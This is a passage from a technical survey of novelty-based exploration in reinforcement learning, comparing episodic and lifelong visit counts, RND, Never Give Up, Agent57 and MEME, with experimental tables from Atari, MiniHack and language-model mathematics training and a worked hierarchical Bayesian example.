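Never Give Up builds on R2D2, an earlier agent with no novelty reward. The full version of Never Give Up learns 32 policies at once in a shared network. Each uses a different weight for the novelty reward, from 0 to 0.3, and the reported scores come from the policy with weight 0. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested a version with a single policy. The table shows average scores over three training runs in three games where rewards are hard to find.

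| Novelty reward | Policies | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R2D2) | 1 | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| RND only (R2D2) | 1 | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic only | 1 | 3,000 | 15,200 | 40,600 |
| Episodic × RND | 1 | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 |
| Episodic only | 32 | 3,000 | 7,700 | 40,500 |
| Episodic × RND | 32 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, nearly all of the improvement came from RND, which alone matched the full agent. The episodic reward alone did little better than no novelty reward. In Pitfall!, only agents with the episodic reward scored more than a negligible number of points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that after 40,000 points in Private Eye, only two rewards remain apart from minor ones. Each is worth around 30,000 points, so the jump from 40,500 to 100,000 reflects just two more rewards.

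In each of five games with frequent rewards, such as Pong and Breakout, the 32-policy agent scored slightly higher without RND, but the differences were within the margins of error.

In Private Eye, R2D2 scored lower with RND than without it. Among the agents with the episodic reward, Pitfall! is the only game in the table where RND seems to have done harm, and only to the single-policy agent. The evidence for harm in Pitfall! is thin. The score of 15,200 without RND has a margin of error of 9,400, which easily covers the gap, and with 32 policies RND slightly raised the final score. However, the 32-policy agent also learned more slowly with RND. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues offer three conjectures:

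- Many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so the agent gets no large reward for discovering a new one.
- The screen shows a timer, which makes frames look new even when the agent stays in the same room.
- Agents trained with RND tend to keep playing with danger instead of moving on, and Pitfall! has many dangers in every room.

The last of these comes from Burda and colleagues. Once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the RND error high. The timer is plausible because RND in Never Give Up works on the whole frame, whereas the episodic count uses an embedding trained to predict the agent's actions, which a timer doesn't help predict.

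### What Agent57 changed

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept Never Give Up's novelty reward, including RND and the upper limit of 5, but changed how the agent learns from the reward and how often it acts on it.

In Never Give Up, one network estimates the value of each action from points and novelty combined. Agent57 has one network for each reward and adds their outputs:

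Q = Q_points + β × Q_novelty

Here Q is the estimated value of an action and β is the weight that the current policy gives to novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed the benefit of separate networks in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Picking up the coin earns a point and ends the episode, so a policy should head straight for the coin to score, but avoid it and visit every other square to collect novelty. As they increased the weight on novelty, the single network learned the coin-seeking policy less well, while the separate networks did much better. The game Surround has a similar conflict, since scoring a point sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played it no better than a random policy, but with separate networks its score was nearly optimal.

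Never Give Up also gathered the same amount of experience with each of its 32 policies, however useful they were. Agent57 instead picks a policy before each game with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing among options based on their past results. In the copies of the agent that gather experience, half of the picks are random. The other half go to the policy with the highest recent average score, after adding a bonus for policies that have seldom been picked. The average includes only the game's own points, so a novelty-seeking policy has to lead to points to keep being picked often. In the game Hero, the algorithm generally preferred policies with a high weight on novelty throughout training. In Gravitar, it started with exploratory policies and moved towards ones that concentrate on points.

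Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up and 52 for R2D2. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect early mistakes with a much later penalty. Novelty probably had little to do with the delay, because R2D2 could beat the benchmark in Skiing without any novelty reward once it gave enough weight to distant rewards.

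R2D2 also gained from the bandit. A version that used it to choose how far ahead to look, still with no novelty reward, exceeded the benchmark in 54 games. The novelty reward and Agent57's other changes raised the score from below the benchmark to above it in only the other three games.

### What MEME retained

Kapturowski and colleagues built MEME from Agent57. It exceeded the benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 took. Their main changes help the agent learn faster and more stably from its experience. They kept the episodic reward, RND, a bandit and a family of policies, but reduced the family from 32 members to 16. In MEME, the two value estimates share most of one network. A version that estimated only their sum performed about equally well, so the separation that helped Agent57 no longer seemed necessary.

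Kapturowski and colleagues write the lifelong factor as (err − μ)/σ, without adding 1. They keep the limits, so the factor rises above 1 only when the error is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The frame from the invented example would get a factor of 3 instead of 4. It isn't clear whether they changed the calculation or only how they wrote it.

Researchers still use RND, including to train language models. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) tests an agent on a simulated chemistry task, mixing paint to get a secondary colour. The agent's final performance was similar when RND replaced its own novelty bonus, but levelled off lower without any bonus. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) compares RND with a coin-flipping network, the learned pseudo-count described in the first section. Both attributed novelty to the same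 relevant features of a state on average, but RND also attributed it to more of the irrelevant ones. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) trains RND's predictor on random draws from a normal distribution instead of one fixed output, which makes it possible to analyse mathematically how the bonus shrinks.

### Between one episode and all of training

A count can cover a few episodes instead of just one or all of training. In the previous section's experiment with a three-episode memory in Montezuma's Revenge, the average score more than doubled from the first episode to the third, although the third episode's score has a margin of error of almost 10,000. In the third episode, the agent also explored more than 30 rooms on average and consistently reached the second level.

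Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the gain to how the memory affects choices that the agent can't undo within an episode, like spending a key. With a lifelong bonus, the agent may switch to another option before it has learned everything it could from the first, and then not return because the first has too little novelty left. If the program empties the memory after every episode, the agent has no incentive to vary its choice. A three-episode memory gives the agent an incentive to try another option, and later makes the first option novel again.

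Suppose an agent with such a memory passes the building's doorway once per episode, and the other neighbours in memory are at the usual distance. The episodic reward at the doorway would be 30.5 in the first episode of each group, 1.0 in the second and 0.71 in the third. The cupboard, which the agent has never seen, would earn 30.5 in every episode. The count would therefore distinguish the doorway from the cupboard in the second and third episodes of each group, but not in the first, when the program has just emptied the memory.

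When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tuned the full agent, they tried emptying the memory after one episode and after three. The memory's capacity can also limit how far back it reaches. With the Atari settings, it can hold one game of the maximum length but not three.

Agent57 contains another count, which covers more than one episode but less than the whole of training. Its bandit gives each policy a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the bandit picked that policy in the last 160 episodes. It ignores earlier episodes because the agent improves as it trains, so old scores are a poor guide to how well a policy would do now.

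RECODE, the method from the previous section that keeps a counter for each cluster of embeddings, has a much longer memory. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* reports that its effective span is several orders of magnitude longer than that of earlier methods that store past observations. RECODE was the first agent to reach the end screen of Pitfall! within the time limit, and its performance was unaffected by noise that significantly degraded RND and Never Give Up. RECODE also changed how the memory groups observations, so the longer span may not explain all of the improvement.

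*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) has the same difficulty. It compares three novelty bonuses for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems. The first is RND, the second is the average distance to the 16 nearest neighbours among the 4,096 most recent correct solutions, and the third is an elliptical bonus like E3B's, but fitted to past correct solutions without a reset. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with the elliptical bonus and 47.4% with the nearest-neighbour bonus. Training without a bonus reached 45.6%, or 47.3% with four times as many steps. The nearest-neighbour bonus has the shortest memory and did worst of the three, but the bonuses also use different formulas, so the result can't show how much memory length mattered.

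## When does each kind of novelty help an agent explore?

To isolate the effect of the counting period, an experiment has to count the same thing in the same task, both over one episode and over all of training. Henaff and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the better period depends on how much the environment changes between episodes and on which feature of the state the program counts.

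### Environments that change between episodes

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, such as the map of a maze, that stays fixed during each episode. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context at random and then a start state within it. The context also affects what actions do. For example, a step north might lead into a room on one map and into a wall on another. The agent must learn one policy that earns the highest average reward over all contexts.

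Montezuma's Revenge and the building in the earlier examples each have only one context because they never change. Simulated houses usually provide between 20 and 1,000 contexts. Games that generate each map from a random seed have a practically unlimited number, so an agent may never see the same map twice.

### Counting positions

The main test used MultiRoom, a MiniHack task in which the agent crosses six connected rooms to reach a goal. The walls consist of lava, and touching them ends the episode. Only the goal gives a reward, so an agent that moves at random almost never earns any. The program counted visits to the agent's coordinates and ignored the rest of the observation. With both counts including the current visit, the two bonuses were:

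lifelong bonus = 1/√N

episodic bonus = 1 if n = 1, otherwise 0

The table shows the average reward over five training runs, with the spread between runs.

| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

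On a single map, the lifelong bonus was nearly perfect. With ten maps, it did about as badly as no bonus, while the episodic bonus worked with any number of maps. The two bonuses also use different formulas, and Henaff and colleagues found that 1/√n did worse than the first-visit rule. But this difference is unlikely to explain why only the lifelong scores collapse as maps are added.

Two variants of the task gave similar results. When the rooms contained moving monsters, switching from one map to unlimited maps cut the lifelong score from 0.99 to 0.00 but left the episodic score at about 0.75. With locked doors that the agent had to kick down, the lifelong score fell from 0.72 to −0.23, while the episodic score fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. In that variant, the episodic bonus had the higher average even on one map, although the lifelong scores varied widely between runs.

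The lifelong count adds up visits to the same coordinates across different maps. If the agent has stood on the square three across and four up 10,000 times over thousands of maps, its bonus there is 0.01, even if the goal on the current map is one square away.

*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) gives a different reason why lifelong novelty usually fails on generated maps: the agent gets trapped around newly generated states. Counting coordinates makes a new map look already visited, but a measure based on the whole observation, such as RND, can make every part of it look new. Since the RND error barely changes over a few visits, an agent could probably keep earning novelty rewards without going far.

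### Where the reset does harm

An agent might face a map that is the same in every episode, with M corridors and a reward at the end of only one. Each episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so an agent that settles on one has a 1/M chance of picking the right one. The count resets after each episode, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to try another corridor.

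Suppose there are five corridors of 20 squares each, only one of them holds the reward, and the agent has walked down the first corridor 100 times. Its next walk there earns an episodic bonus of 20, the same as a walk down any other corridor. This bonus gives it no reason to switch, so the chance that it has settled on the right corridor is 20%. Its lifelong bonus for the first corridor has dropped to about 0.1 per square, or 2 in total, compared with 20 for a corridor it has never entered. With the lifelong bonus, the agent will therefore move on until it finds the reward.

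Henaff and colleagues compared the two bonuses on a fixed map of MiniHack's Corridors task, where the agent usually has to explore several dead ends before it finds the exit. The lifelong bonus scored 0.96 ± 0.03. The episodic bonus scored 0.10 ± 0.68, with very inconsistent results across runs.

### What the program counts

The lifelong bonus also succeeded on unlimited maps when the program counted the game's text messages instead of positions, so the choice between lifelong and episodic counts depends on more than whether the environment is fixed or changing. In KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key and unlock a small room that contains the exit, and the key, room and exit all move between episodes. The lifelong bonus scored 0.97 and the episodic bonus 0.89 with message counts, but neither solved the task with position counts.

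The same change, from counting positions to counting messages, reversed the result in MultiRoom. On the same task, with unlimited maps in both cases, the lifelong score rose from 0.00 to 0.99, while the episodic score fell from 0.87 to 0.59 (with a large spread of 0.49).

Henaff and colleagues explain this by asking how much a counted feature is worth in different contexts. The optimal value V\* of a state is the total reward that the best possible policy can expect from there. For each feature z, which may be a pair of coordinates or a message, and each context c, they define

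V(z, c) = the lowest V\*(s) among the reachable states s in context c that have feature z

Because a feature's value is the lowest value of any state that has it, a feature with a high value appears only in states with high values. A message that a door has opened is valuable on every map because the agent is now closer to the goal. A particular square may be next to the goal on one map but far from it on another, so its lowest value may be low.

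As training continues, a lifelong bonus drives the agent from one feature to the next. If a feature's value hardly changes between contexts, the agent eventually finds a valuable one and earns a high reward in every context. If the value does change, the agent may have used up a feature's bonus before it reaches a context where that feature is valuable. An episodic bonus avoids this problem because it encourages the agent to cover every feature in every episode. This is harder than covering them over many episodes, and impossible when the episode is too short, as in the corridor example.

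To measure how much values change between two contexts, they list the values of all features in each context and compute the cosine similarity of the lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if everything valuable in one context is worthless in the other. The average was 0.198 for positions in MultiRoom, 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom and 0.951 for messages in MultiRoom. The lifelong bonus failed in the first case and succeeded in the other two, as the explanation predicts.

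They also report that the similarity for positions falls from 1 with a single map to 0.465 with three maps, 0.358 with five and 0.278 with ten, alongside the falling lifelong scores. This adds less support than it seems to, because a short calculation reproduces these figures from the number of maps alone. The average is over random pairs of maps. With K maps, a pair consists of the same map twice in one case out of K, and its similarity is then 1. If any two different maps have a similarity of 0.198, the average is

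1/K + (1 − 1/K) × 0.198

For K = 3, 5 and 10, this gives exactly the published values. The change from positions to messages is better evidence because it alters the similarity but not the number of maps.

To choose a bonus using this account, a designer would need some idea of the optimal values before the agent has solved the task. Henaff and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in complex environments or with learned features, so they also looked for a combination that works in both kinds of environment.

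### Multiplying the two bonuses

Several earlier methods already combined different signals. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for actions that change the embedding φ of its observation, and divide by an episodic count:

RIDE bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √n

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. RIDE has no lifelong count, and the reward doesn't diminish over training. NovelD, which the previous section mentioned, multiplies a lifelong measure by an episodic one:

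NovelD bonus = max(err(s′) − c × err(s), 0) if this is the episode's first visit to s′, otherwise 0

The errors come from RND. Henaff and colleagues set c to 0.1, so a step can earn a bonus even if the error falls. For example, a move from an error of 0.10 to one of 0.02 earns 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. A third method, AGAC, rewards the agent for acting differently from a second network that learns to imitate it, and adds a term proportional to 1/√n to that reward.

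According to Henaff and colleagues, earlier methods had mostly relied on heuristics to combine episodic and lifelong bonuses. The RIDE and NovelD papers say only that the episodic part stops the agent from going back and forth between the same states. Henaff and colleagues multiply the two count bonuses, so the agent earns 1/√N on its first visit to a feature in each episode, where N is the feature's lifelong count, and nothing on later visits in that episode.

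| Task | Counted feature | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, unlimited maps | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors, one map | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom, unlimited maps | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom, unlimited maps | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The product of the two bonuses did well in all four cases, including the first, where the lifelong bonus alone scored nothing. If the agent starts in different parts of the map about equally often, the lifelong bonus declines at a similar rate everywhere. Suppose it has reached 0.01 on every square. Alone, it then gives 0.01 for any step, including a step back to the square the agent just left. The product gives 0.01 for a square that is new to the episode and zero for a repeat, so it works like a scaled-down episodic bonus. In Corridors, every corridor earns the same episodic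 bonus, so the lifelong bonus determines which one the agent tries next.

### From counts to images

The next tests used images, with RND as the lifelong bonus and E3B as the episodic one. Habitat is a simulator with realistic 3D scans of 1,000 indoor spaces. The agent trained on 800 of them without task reward, and Henaff and colleagues measured how much of the floor area it saw in spaces it had never visited. E3B did well, while RND did poorly, as did another lifelong bonus based on errors in predicting the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has a single context, RND did well and E3B did poorly.

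In Montezuma's Revenge, multiplying E3B by RND gave nearly the same performance as RND alone. In Habitat, the product beat the lifelong bonuses but not E3B alone. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the pattern agrees with the count experiments. The product is a compromise, since a designer who knows that every house will be new would do better with E3B.

The largest comparison covered 16 MiniHack tasks with generated maps, with five runs per task. Henaff and colleagues combined E3B with the lifelong part of RND, NovelD or AGAC, either multiplying the two or adding them. Multiplying by RND or NovelD produced a large and statistically significant improvement over E3B alone, in both the median and the average of the middle half of the scores. Adding any of the three made no meaningful difference, even after they tuned the weight of the lifelong part over values from 1 to 100,000.

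They attribute this to how the two parts change during training. The lifelong part shrinks greatly, while the episodic part resets each episode. On the four tasks where they plotted the bonuses, the episodic part even grew for a while as the agent learned to collect it, then fell once the agent found the real reward. So when the two parts are added, the episodic part comes to dominate.

For example, suppose two places are both new to the episode, and each has an episodic bonus of 1. Their lifelong bonuses are 0.5 and 0.1 early in training, and 0.005 and 0.001 later.

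| | Less familiar place | More familiar place |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, early | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Sum, late | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| Product, early | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product, late | 0.005 | 0.001 |

By the later stage, the two places have almost equal sums, but the less familiar place's product is still five times the other's. Both products are now small, but the program divides bonuses by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which restores their size relative to the task's reward.

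Never Give Up also multiplies its two parts, but its nearest-neighbour bonus worked poorly in these tasks. When Henaff and colleagues paired that bonus with NovelD's lifelong part, the combination did better than no bonus, which averaged zero, but considerably worse than the versions with E3B. They suggest that ordinary distance is the problem, because a coordinate with large values can outweigh more informative ones. E3B rescales the coordinates according to how much they have varied in the episode. This comparison did not test the complete Never Give Up agent, which also limits the lifelong factor.

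### Tests since 2023

In newer experiments, too, lifelong novelty alone did badly when maps changed. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* compares eight exploration methods on eight tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with generated maps. RND was almost ineffective, and Never Give Up did poorly, possibly because its designers had tuned its episodic reward for Atari. NovelD was the strongest of the earlier methods. Its episodic count did much worse without the lifelong part, which suggests that lifelong novelty can still help on changing maps when it is multiplied by an episodic count.

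NovelD's advantage depended on observations repeating exactly. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, NovelD failed completely, while E3B still performed reasonably well. Their own temporal-distance reward did best both with and without the noise. It worked less well when they replaced the distance to the closest remembered state with the average distance to the ten closest. Since all of these methods reset every episode, the experiment shows how much the measure of similarity matters even when novelty is counted over the same period.

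Researchers have also looked for better ways to combine the two periods. *ELEMENT* (2024) rewards a simulated four-legged robot for visiting varied states both within an episode and over its lifetime, and reports that the robot explored in all directions. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, avoid choosing a weight or a multiplication rule by deriving one reward from information theory. Their agent plans over imagined sequences of 15 steps, using several models of the environment that it trains on all its past experience. Simplified, the reward for each step is

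log(D + v − R)

D is how much the models disagree about the step, which indicates a lack of data. R is the part of that disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for, and v is a constant for random variation. In an invented example with v = 1, the reward for a place with D = 4 is log 5, or about 1.6, when the plan first reaches it. If R is 3.5 on a second visit, the reward drops to log 1.5, or about 0.4. The reward for a well-known place with D = 0.1 is only about 0.1, even on the first visit.

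On a seven-room version of MultiRoom, Joseph and colleagues' agent succeeded about ten times as often as one rewarded for disagreement alone. But on another MiniGrid task, a method that rewards spread-out states had about twice as many successes as their agent. The correction for repeats also applies to places in a short plan, which may differ from the places the agent has visited in the episode.

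Whether an episodic bonus helps also depends on the agent's memory and on the task's own reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested E3B and NovelD with six types of network, with ten runs each. In the invisible-path task described earlier, E3B raised the success rate of a network called GatedDeltaNet from 17% to 63%, but that of a GRU, an older type of memory network, only from 14% to 18%. In a second task, where the agent has to find an object and remember it until it reaches a junction, the GRU improved from 50% (chance) to 92%. Neither bonus made a substantial difference in a third task, where the agent reproduces a sequence shown on a fixed schedule, because exploring can't reveal anything extra.

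They also changed the reward in the invisible-path task. A small penalty for each step off the path reduced every network's success rate to zero, because the agents stayed where they were safe. Adding either bonus brought the better networks back to between 55% and 59%. When the agent instead earned a reward for each step of progress, E3B lowered a RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) likewise found, over 20 runs, that an episodic count bonus did not consistently help agents transfer what they had learned to later tasks. Neither result shows whether a purely lifelong bonus would have done better.

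For agents that operate software, *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) uses a lifelong measure of novelty. The agent earns a reward when its action runs program code that no earlier action in any episode has run. The record of code already run never resets because, according to the paper, the agent could otherwise cycle through a few screens and keep collecting rewards. This fits the account based on feature values, as long as the software stays the same between episodes.

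### Past answers and parallel answers

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems face a similar choice. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) distinguishes historical exploration, which covers all of training, from batch exploration, which covers only the answers the model generates together for one question. The historical bonus for a final answer is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to the same question. The batch method penalises duplicates, so if three of eight answers are the same, each matches two others and receives a penalty of 2/8.

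A batch is only loosely comparable to an episode, because its answers are separate attempts made in parallel, but each method can still fail in ways similar to the earlier examples. With the batch penalty, the model could give the same eight wrong answers in every round, like an agent that returns to the same corridor in every episode. With the historical bonus, it could fill a whole batch with copies of the answer it has tried least.

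Song and colleagues found that the model solved more training questions with the historical method but kept its answers more varied with the batch method. In batches of eight, it gave an average of 3.23 different answers with the batch method, 2.93 with the historical one and 2.88 with neither. By the end of training, the model was also more likely to get at least one correct answer in many attempts at a test question with the batch method. Song and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

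The plain historical bonus improved results in training but did not consistently improve them on test questions. Song and colleagues point out that the grading is deterministic, so one attempt is enough to learn whether an answer is correct. Yet the bonus is still 0.71 after two attempts and 0.5 after four. They improved the test results by subtracting a constant from the bonus, which turns it into a penalty for answers the model has given often.

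A bonus can help an agent score well without accurately measuring what the agent has left to learn. On MultiRoom's single map, the agent with the episodic bonus scored 0.83 even though the bonus's count ignored all earlier episodes. The experiments measured rewards, explored area and correct answers, which show whether a bonus sent the agent somewhere useful. To test how well a count measures what an agent does not know, researchers would have to compare the count with the agent's errors.

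## Which count measures what the agent does not know?

An agent's lasting knowledge is stored in its network's weights, which don't change when the program resets n. If the agent could predict what lies behind the building's familiar doorway at the end of episode 1,000, it can predict it equally well at the start of episode 1,001, even though n has gone from 1 to 0. Over many episodes, the agent's knowledge grows, but n is still 0 when the agent first reaches the doorway in each episode.

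The argument for the lifelong count is that an episodic count ignores earlier episodes, so it cannot reflect what the agent retains from them. If the doorway has a fixed average reward, for example, the agent can estimate it from all 1,000 earlier visits.

### Visits and uncertainty in Deep Sea

*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) compares visit counts with an agent's own uncertainty. The test environment, Deep Sea, is a square grid in which a diver starts at the top left. Each step moves the diver down one row and either left or right, and the diver reaches the treasure only by going right every time.

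Their agent uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and also estimates a range around each weight for how far it could be from its best setting. The range is narrow if changing the weight would have strongly affected the agent's predictions on past data. All the ranges also shrink with the square root of the total number of steps the agent has taken, which the program never resets. To find the uncertainty of an action's value, the program draws many sets of weights from these ranges, computes the value with each set, and takes the standard deviation of the results.

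Schmitt and colleagues let a diver move at random for 100 episodes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The agent's uncertainty roughly fell as the number of visits to a cell rose, and was clearly highest at unvisited cells. They show this in a plot that groups cells by visit count, and don't report a correlation.

The episodic count cannot account for this pattern. The diver goes down a row at every step, so it can't visit the same cell twice in an episode, and n is 0 on arrival at every cell. N varies widely, because the diver visits the starting cell in all 100 episodes but reaches the bottom right corner only by moving right 29 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 540 million per episode.

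The evidence has two limits. Schmitt and colleagues ran the comparison as a sanity check on their uncertainty estimate, so they assumed that uncertainty should fall with visits and did not compare either quantity with the agent's actual errors. Deep Sea also keeps the same layout across episodes, so the agent did not have to learn anything afresh in each one.

### What only the current episode can teach

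Now suppose that every episode takes place in a new maze. After a thousand mazes, the agent knows what walls and doors do, but it doesn't know where the exit of the current maze is. It can learn that only from the current episode's data, and n measures how much of that data there is.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robotic zookeeper that trains in a limited number of zoos and must then find the otters in a new one. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of the enclosures. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read the training zoos' maps perfectly, so following the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo, if it misreads the map more than 5% of the time, it should look through the windows instead. Although the map shows exactly where the otters are, a robot that can't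 read it reliably is in the same position as one that can't see the location.

Ghosh and colleagues consider all the environments that are compatible with what the agent saw in training. They treat a new episode as if it took place in one of these environments, chosen at random and not revealed to the agent. The agent can learn about which environment it is in from what happens during the episode, so the best policy generally has to remember the episode so far.

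Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing. It guesses the label, loses a point if it is wrong, and tries again with the same picture until it is right. An agent trained with DQN, a common form of Q-learning with a neural network, always gave the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess on every later step. They compared it with a version that moved on to its next most likely label after each mistake. The two performed equally well in training, but the second did better on new pictures. If the right label is the agent's third choice, the second version loses two points, while the DQN agent loses a point on every step until the episode ends.

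This weakens the argument from weights. After two wrong guesses, the agent that works by elimination knows that two labels don't fit this picture. It learned this during the episode and stores it in a memory of the episode, without any change to its weights.

An agent can get worse at handling new contexts even as its lifelong count rises. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, another standard method, on only 50 levels of a maze game. As training went on, its score on new levels fell and ended below that of the random policy it had started with. Meanwhile, a program counting its visits to each position would have recorded more and more experience.

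### A belief about the current task

In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, the agent acts on the current state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The agent updates this belief after each observation. Calculating the belief exactly is feasible only for the smallest problems, so *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to approximate it. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks to learn new ones quickly.

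Their system has three parts. An encoder reads everything that has happened so far in the current task and outputs a belief, which is a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task. A decoder uses the belief to predict states and rewards over the whole task, including steps the encoder hasn't seen, so the belief has to contain information about places the agent has not yet reached. The policy receives the current state and the belief. The weights don't change after training, so anything the agent learns about a new task has to show up in the belief.

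Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this on a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal. As the trained agent searched, the predicted chance of a reward dropped to zero at the cells it had visited. Once the agent found the goal, the variances in its belief also fell close to zero.

During the search, the belief matches the episodic count, since the agent has ruled out only the cells with n of at least 1. They stop matching when the agent finds the goal. There is only one goal, so the agent can then rule out every other cell, including those where n is still 0. A count of visits to each place doesn't show that one observation can settle a question about many places.

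To measure what the agent knows about the context, the program should reset the episodic count when the context changes, which may be later than the end of a run. In this grid, the program returns the agent to its starting point every 15 steps, but the goal stays in place for several of these runs. The agent keeps its belief between runs and can go straight back to the goal. A count that restarted every 15 steps would discard visits that were still informative.

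The belief also depends on the weights, because the encoder learned from all the training tasks how to interpret its input. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that this interpretation is likely to be wrong if a new task is unlike those in training. An agent could then visit a cell many times, raising n each time, and still draw the wrong conclusion about the task.

### A model with both kinds of ignorance

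How much earlier episodes help depends on how much contexts differ. The following calculation is this report's own, but it uses a simple case of a model that Hong, Kveton and colleagues analysed in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (2021).

Suppose an agent explores one dungeon per episode and estimates the average reward for opening a chest. Each dungeon has its own average, and these averages vary around a shared mean μ with variance τ². Rewards from individual chests vary around their dungeon's average with variance σ². The agent knows τ² and σ² but at first knows nothing about μ. It has opened k chests in each of m earlier dungeons and n chests in the current one.

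1. The average of k chests from one earlier dungeon differs from that dungeon's true average with variance σ²/k. The true average itself differs from μ with variance τ². As an estimate of μ, the result therefore has variance τ² + σ²/k.
2. Averaging over m dungeons divides this by m, so the variance of the agent's estimate of μ is v = (τ² + σ²/k)/m.
3. The new dungeon's average differs from μ with variance τ², so on arrival the agent's uncertainty about it is v + τ².
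4. Independent sources of information combine by adding the reciprocals of their variances. The n chests in the current dungeon contribute n/σ².

The remaining variance is therefore

1/(1/(v + τ²) + n/σ²)

If τ² = 0, all dungeons are alike and the formula simplifies to σ²/(mk + n) = σ²/N, so only the lifelong count matters. If τ² is very large, the agent learns almost nothing about the current dungeon from earlier ones, and the formula approaches σ²/n, so only the episodic count matters. Taking square roots gives a standard error of σ/√N when everything carries over between episodes and σ/√n when nothing does. Exploration bonuses of 1/√N and 1/√n have these same forms.

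The table gives the remaining variance for σ² = 1 and 100 earlier dungeons with 10 chests each.

| n | N | τ² = 0 | τ² = 0.01 | τ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1,004 | 0.0010 | 0.0106 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 | 0.0099 |

On arrival, the agent has n = 0 and N = 1,000 in all three worlds, but its uncertainty is about a thousand times greater in the last than in the first. It can't tell which world it is in, even from both counts together. Four more chests remove almost none of the variance if τ² = 0, but four-fifths of it if τ² = 1.

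The formula also gives the number of chests in the current dungeon that would be as informative as all 1,000 earlier ones, which is σ²/(v + τ²). This number is 1,000 if τ² = 0, about 90 if τ² = 0.01, and about 1 if τ² = 1. The right index of ignorance about the current dungeon is n plus this number, and that sum usually lies between n and N.

More training doesn't always help, either. If τ² = 1 and the agent has explored 10,000 earlier dungeons instead of 100, N on arrival rises from 1,000 to 100,000. An index of 1/√N falls from 0.032 to 0.0032, but the variance falls only from 1.011 to 1.0001, because it can't drop below τ² until the agent opens a chest in the new dungeon.

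The lifelong count is an imperfect measure even for the shared mean μ. In the next table, N is still 1,000 and τ² is still 1, but the chests are spread over different numbers of dungeons.

| Earlier dungeons | Chests in each | Variance of the estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 |

After opening a thousand chests in one dungeon, the agent is about 500 times as uncertain about μ as it would be after opening one chest in each of a thousand dungeons. Hong and colleagues explain that each earlier task acts as a single observation of the shared mean, and that the variance of this observation never falls below τ², however long the agent spends on the task. An agent that has trained long on a few maps may therefore have a very high N and still know little about maps in general.

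The agent can tell which world it is in only by looking at the rewards. Across the earlier dungeons, the averages of ten chests would have variance τ² + σ²/k, which is 0.1 if τ² = 0 and 1.1 if τ² = 1. With 100 dungeons, that difference would be easy to see. Hong and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent knows both variances, but in their experiments they estimated them from past data.

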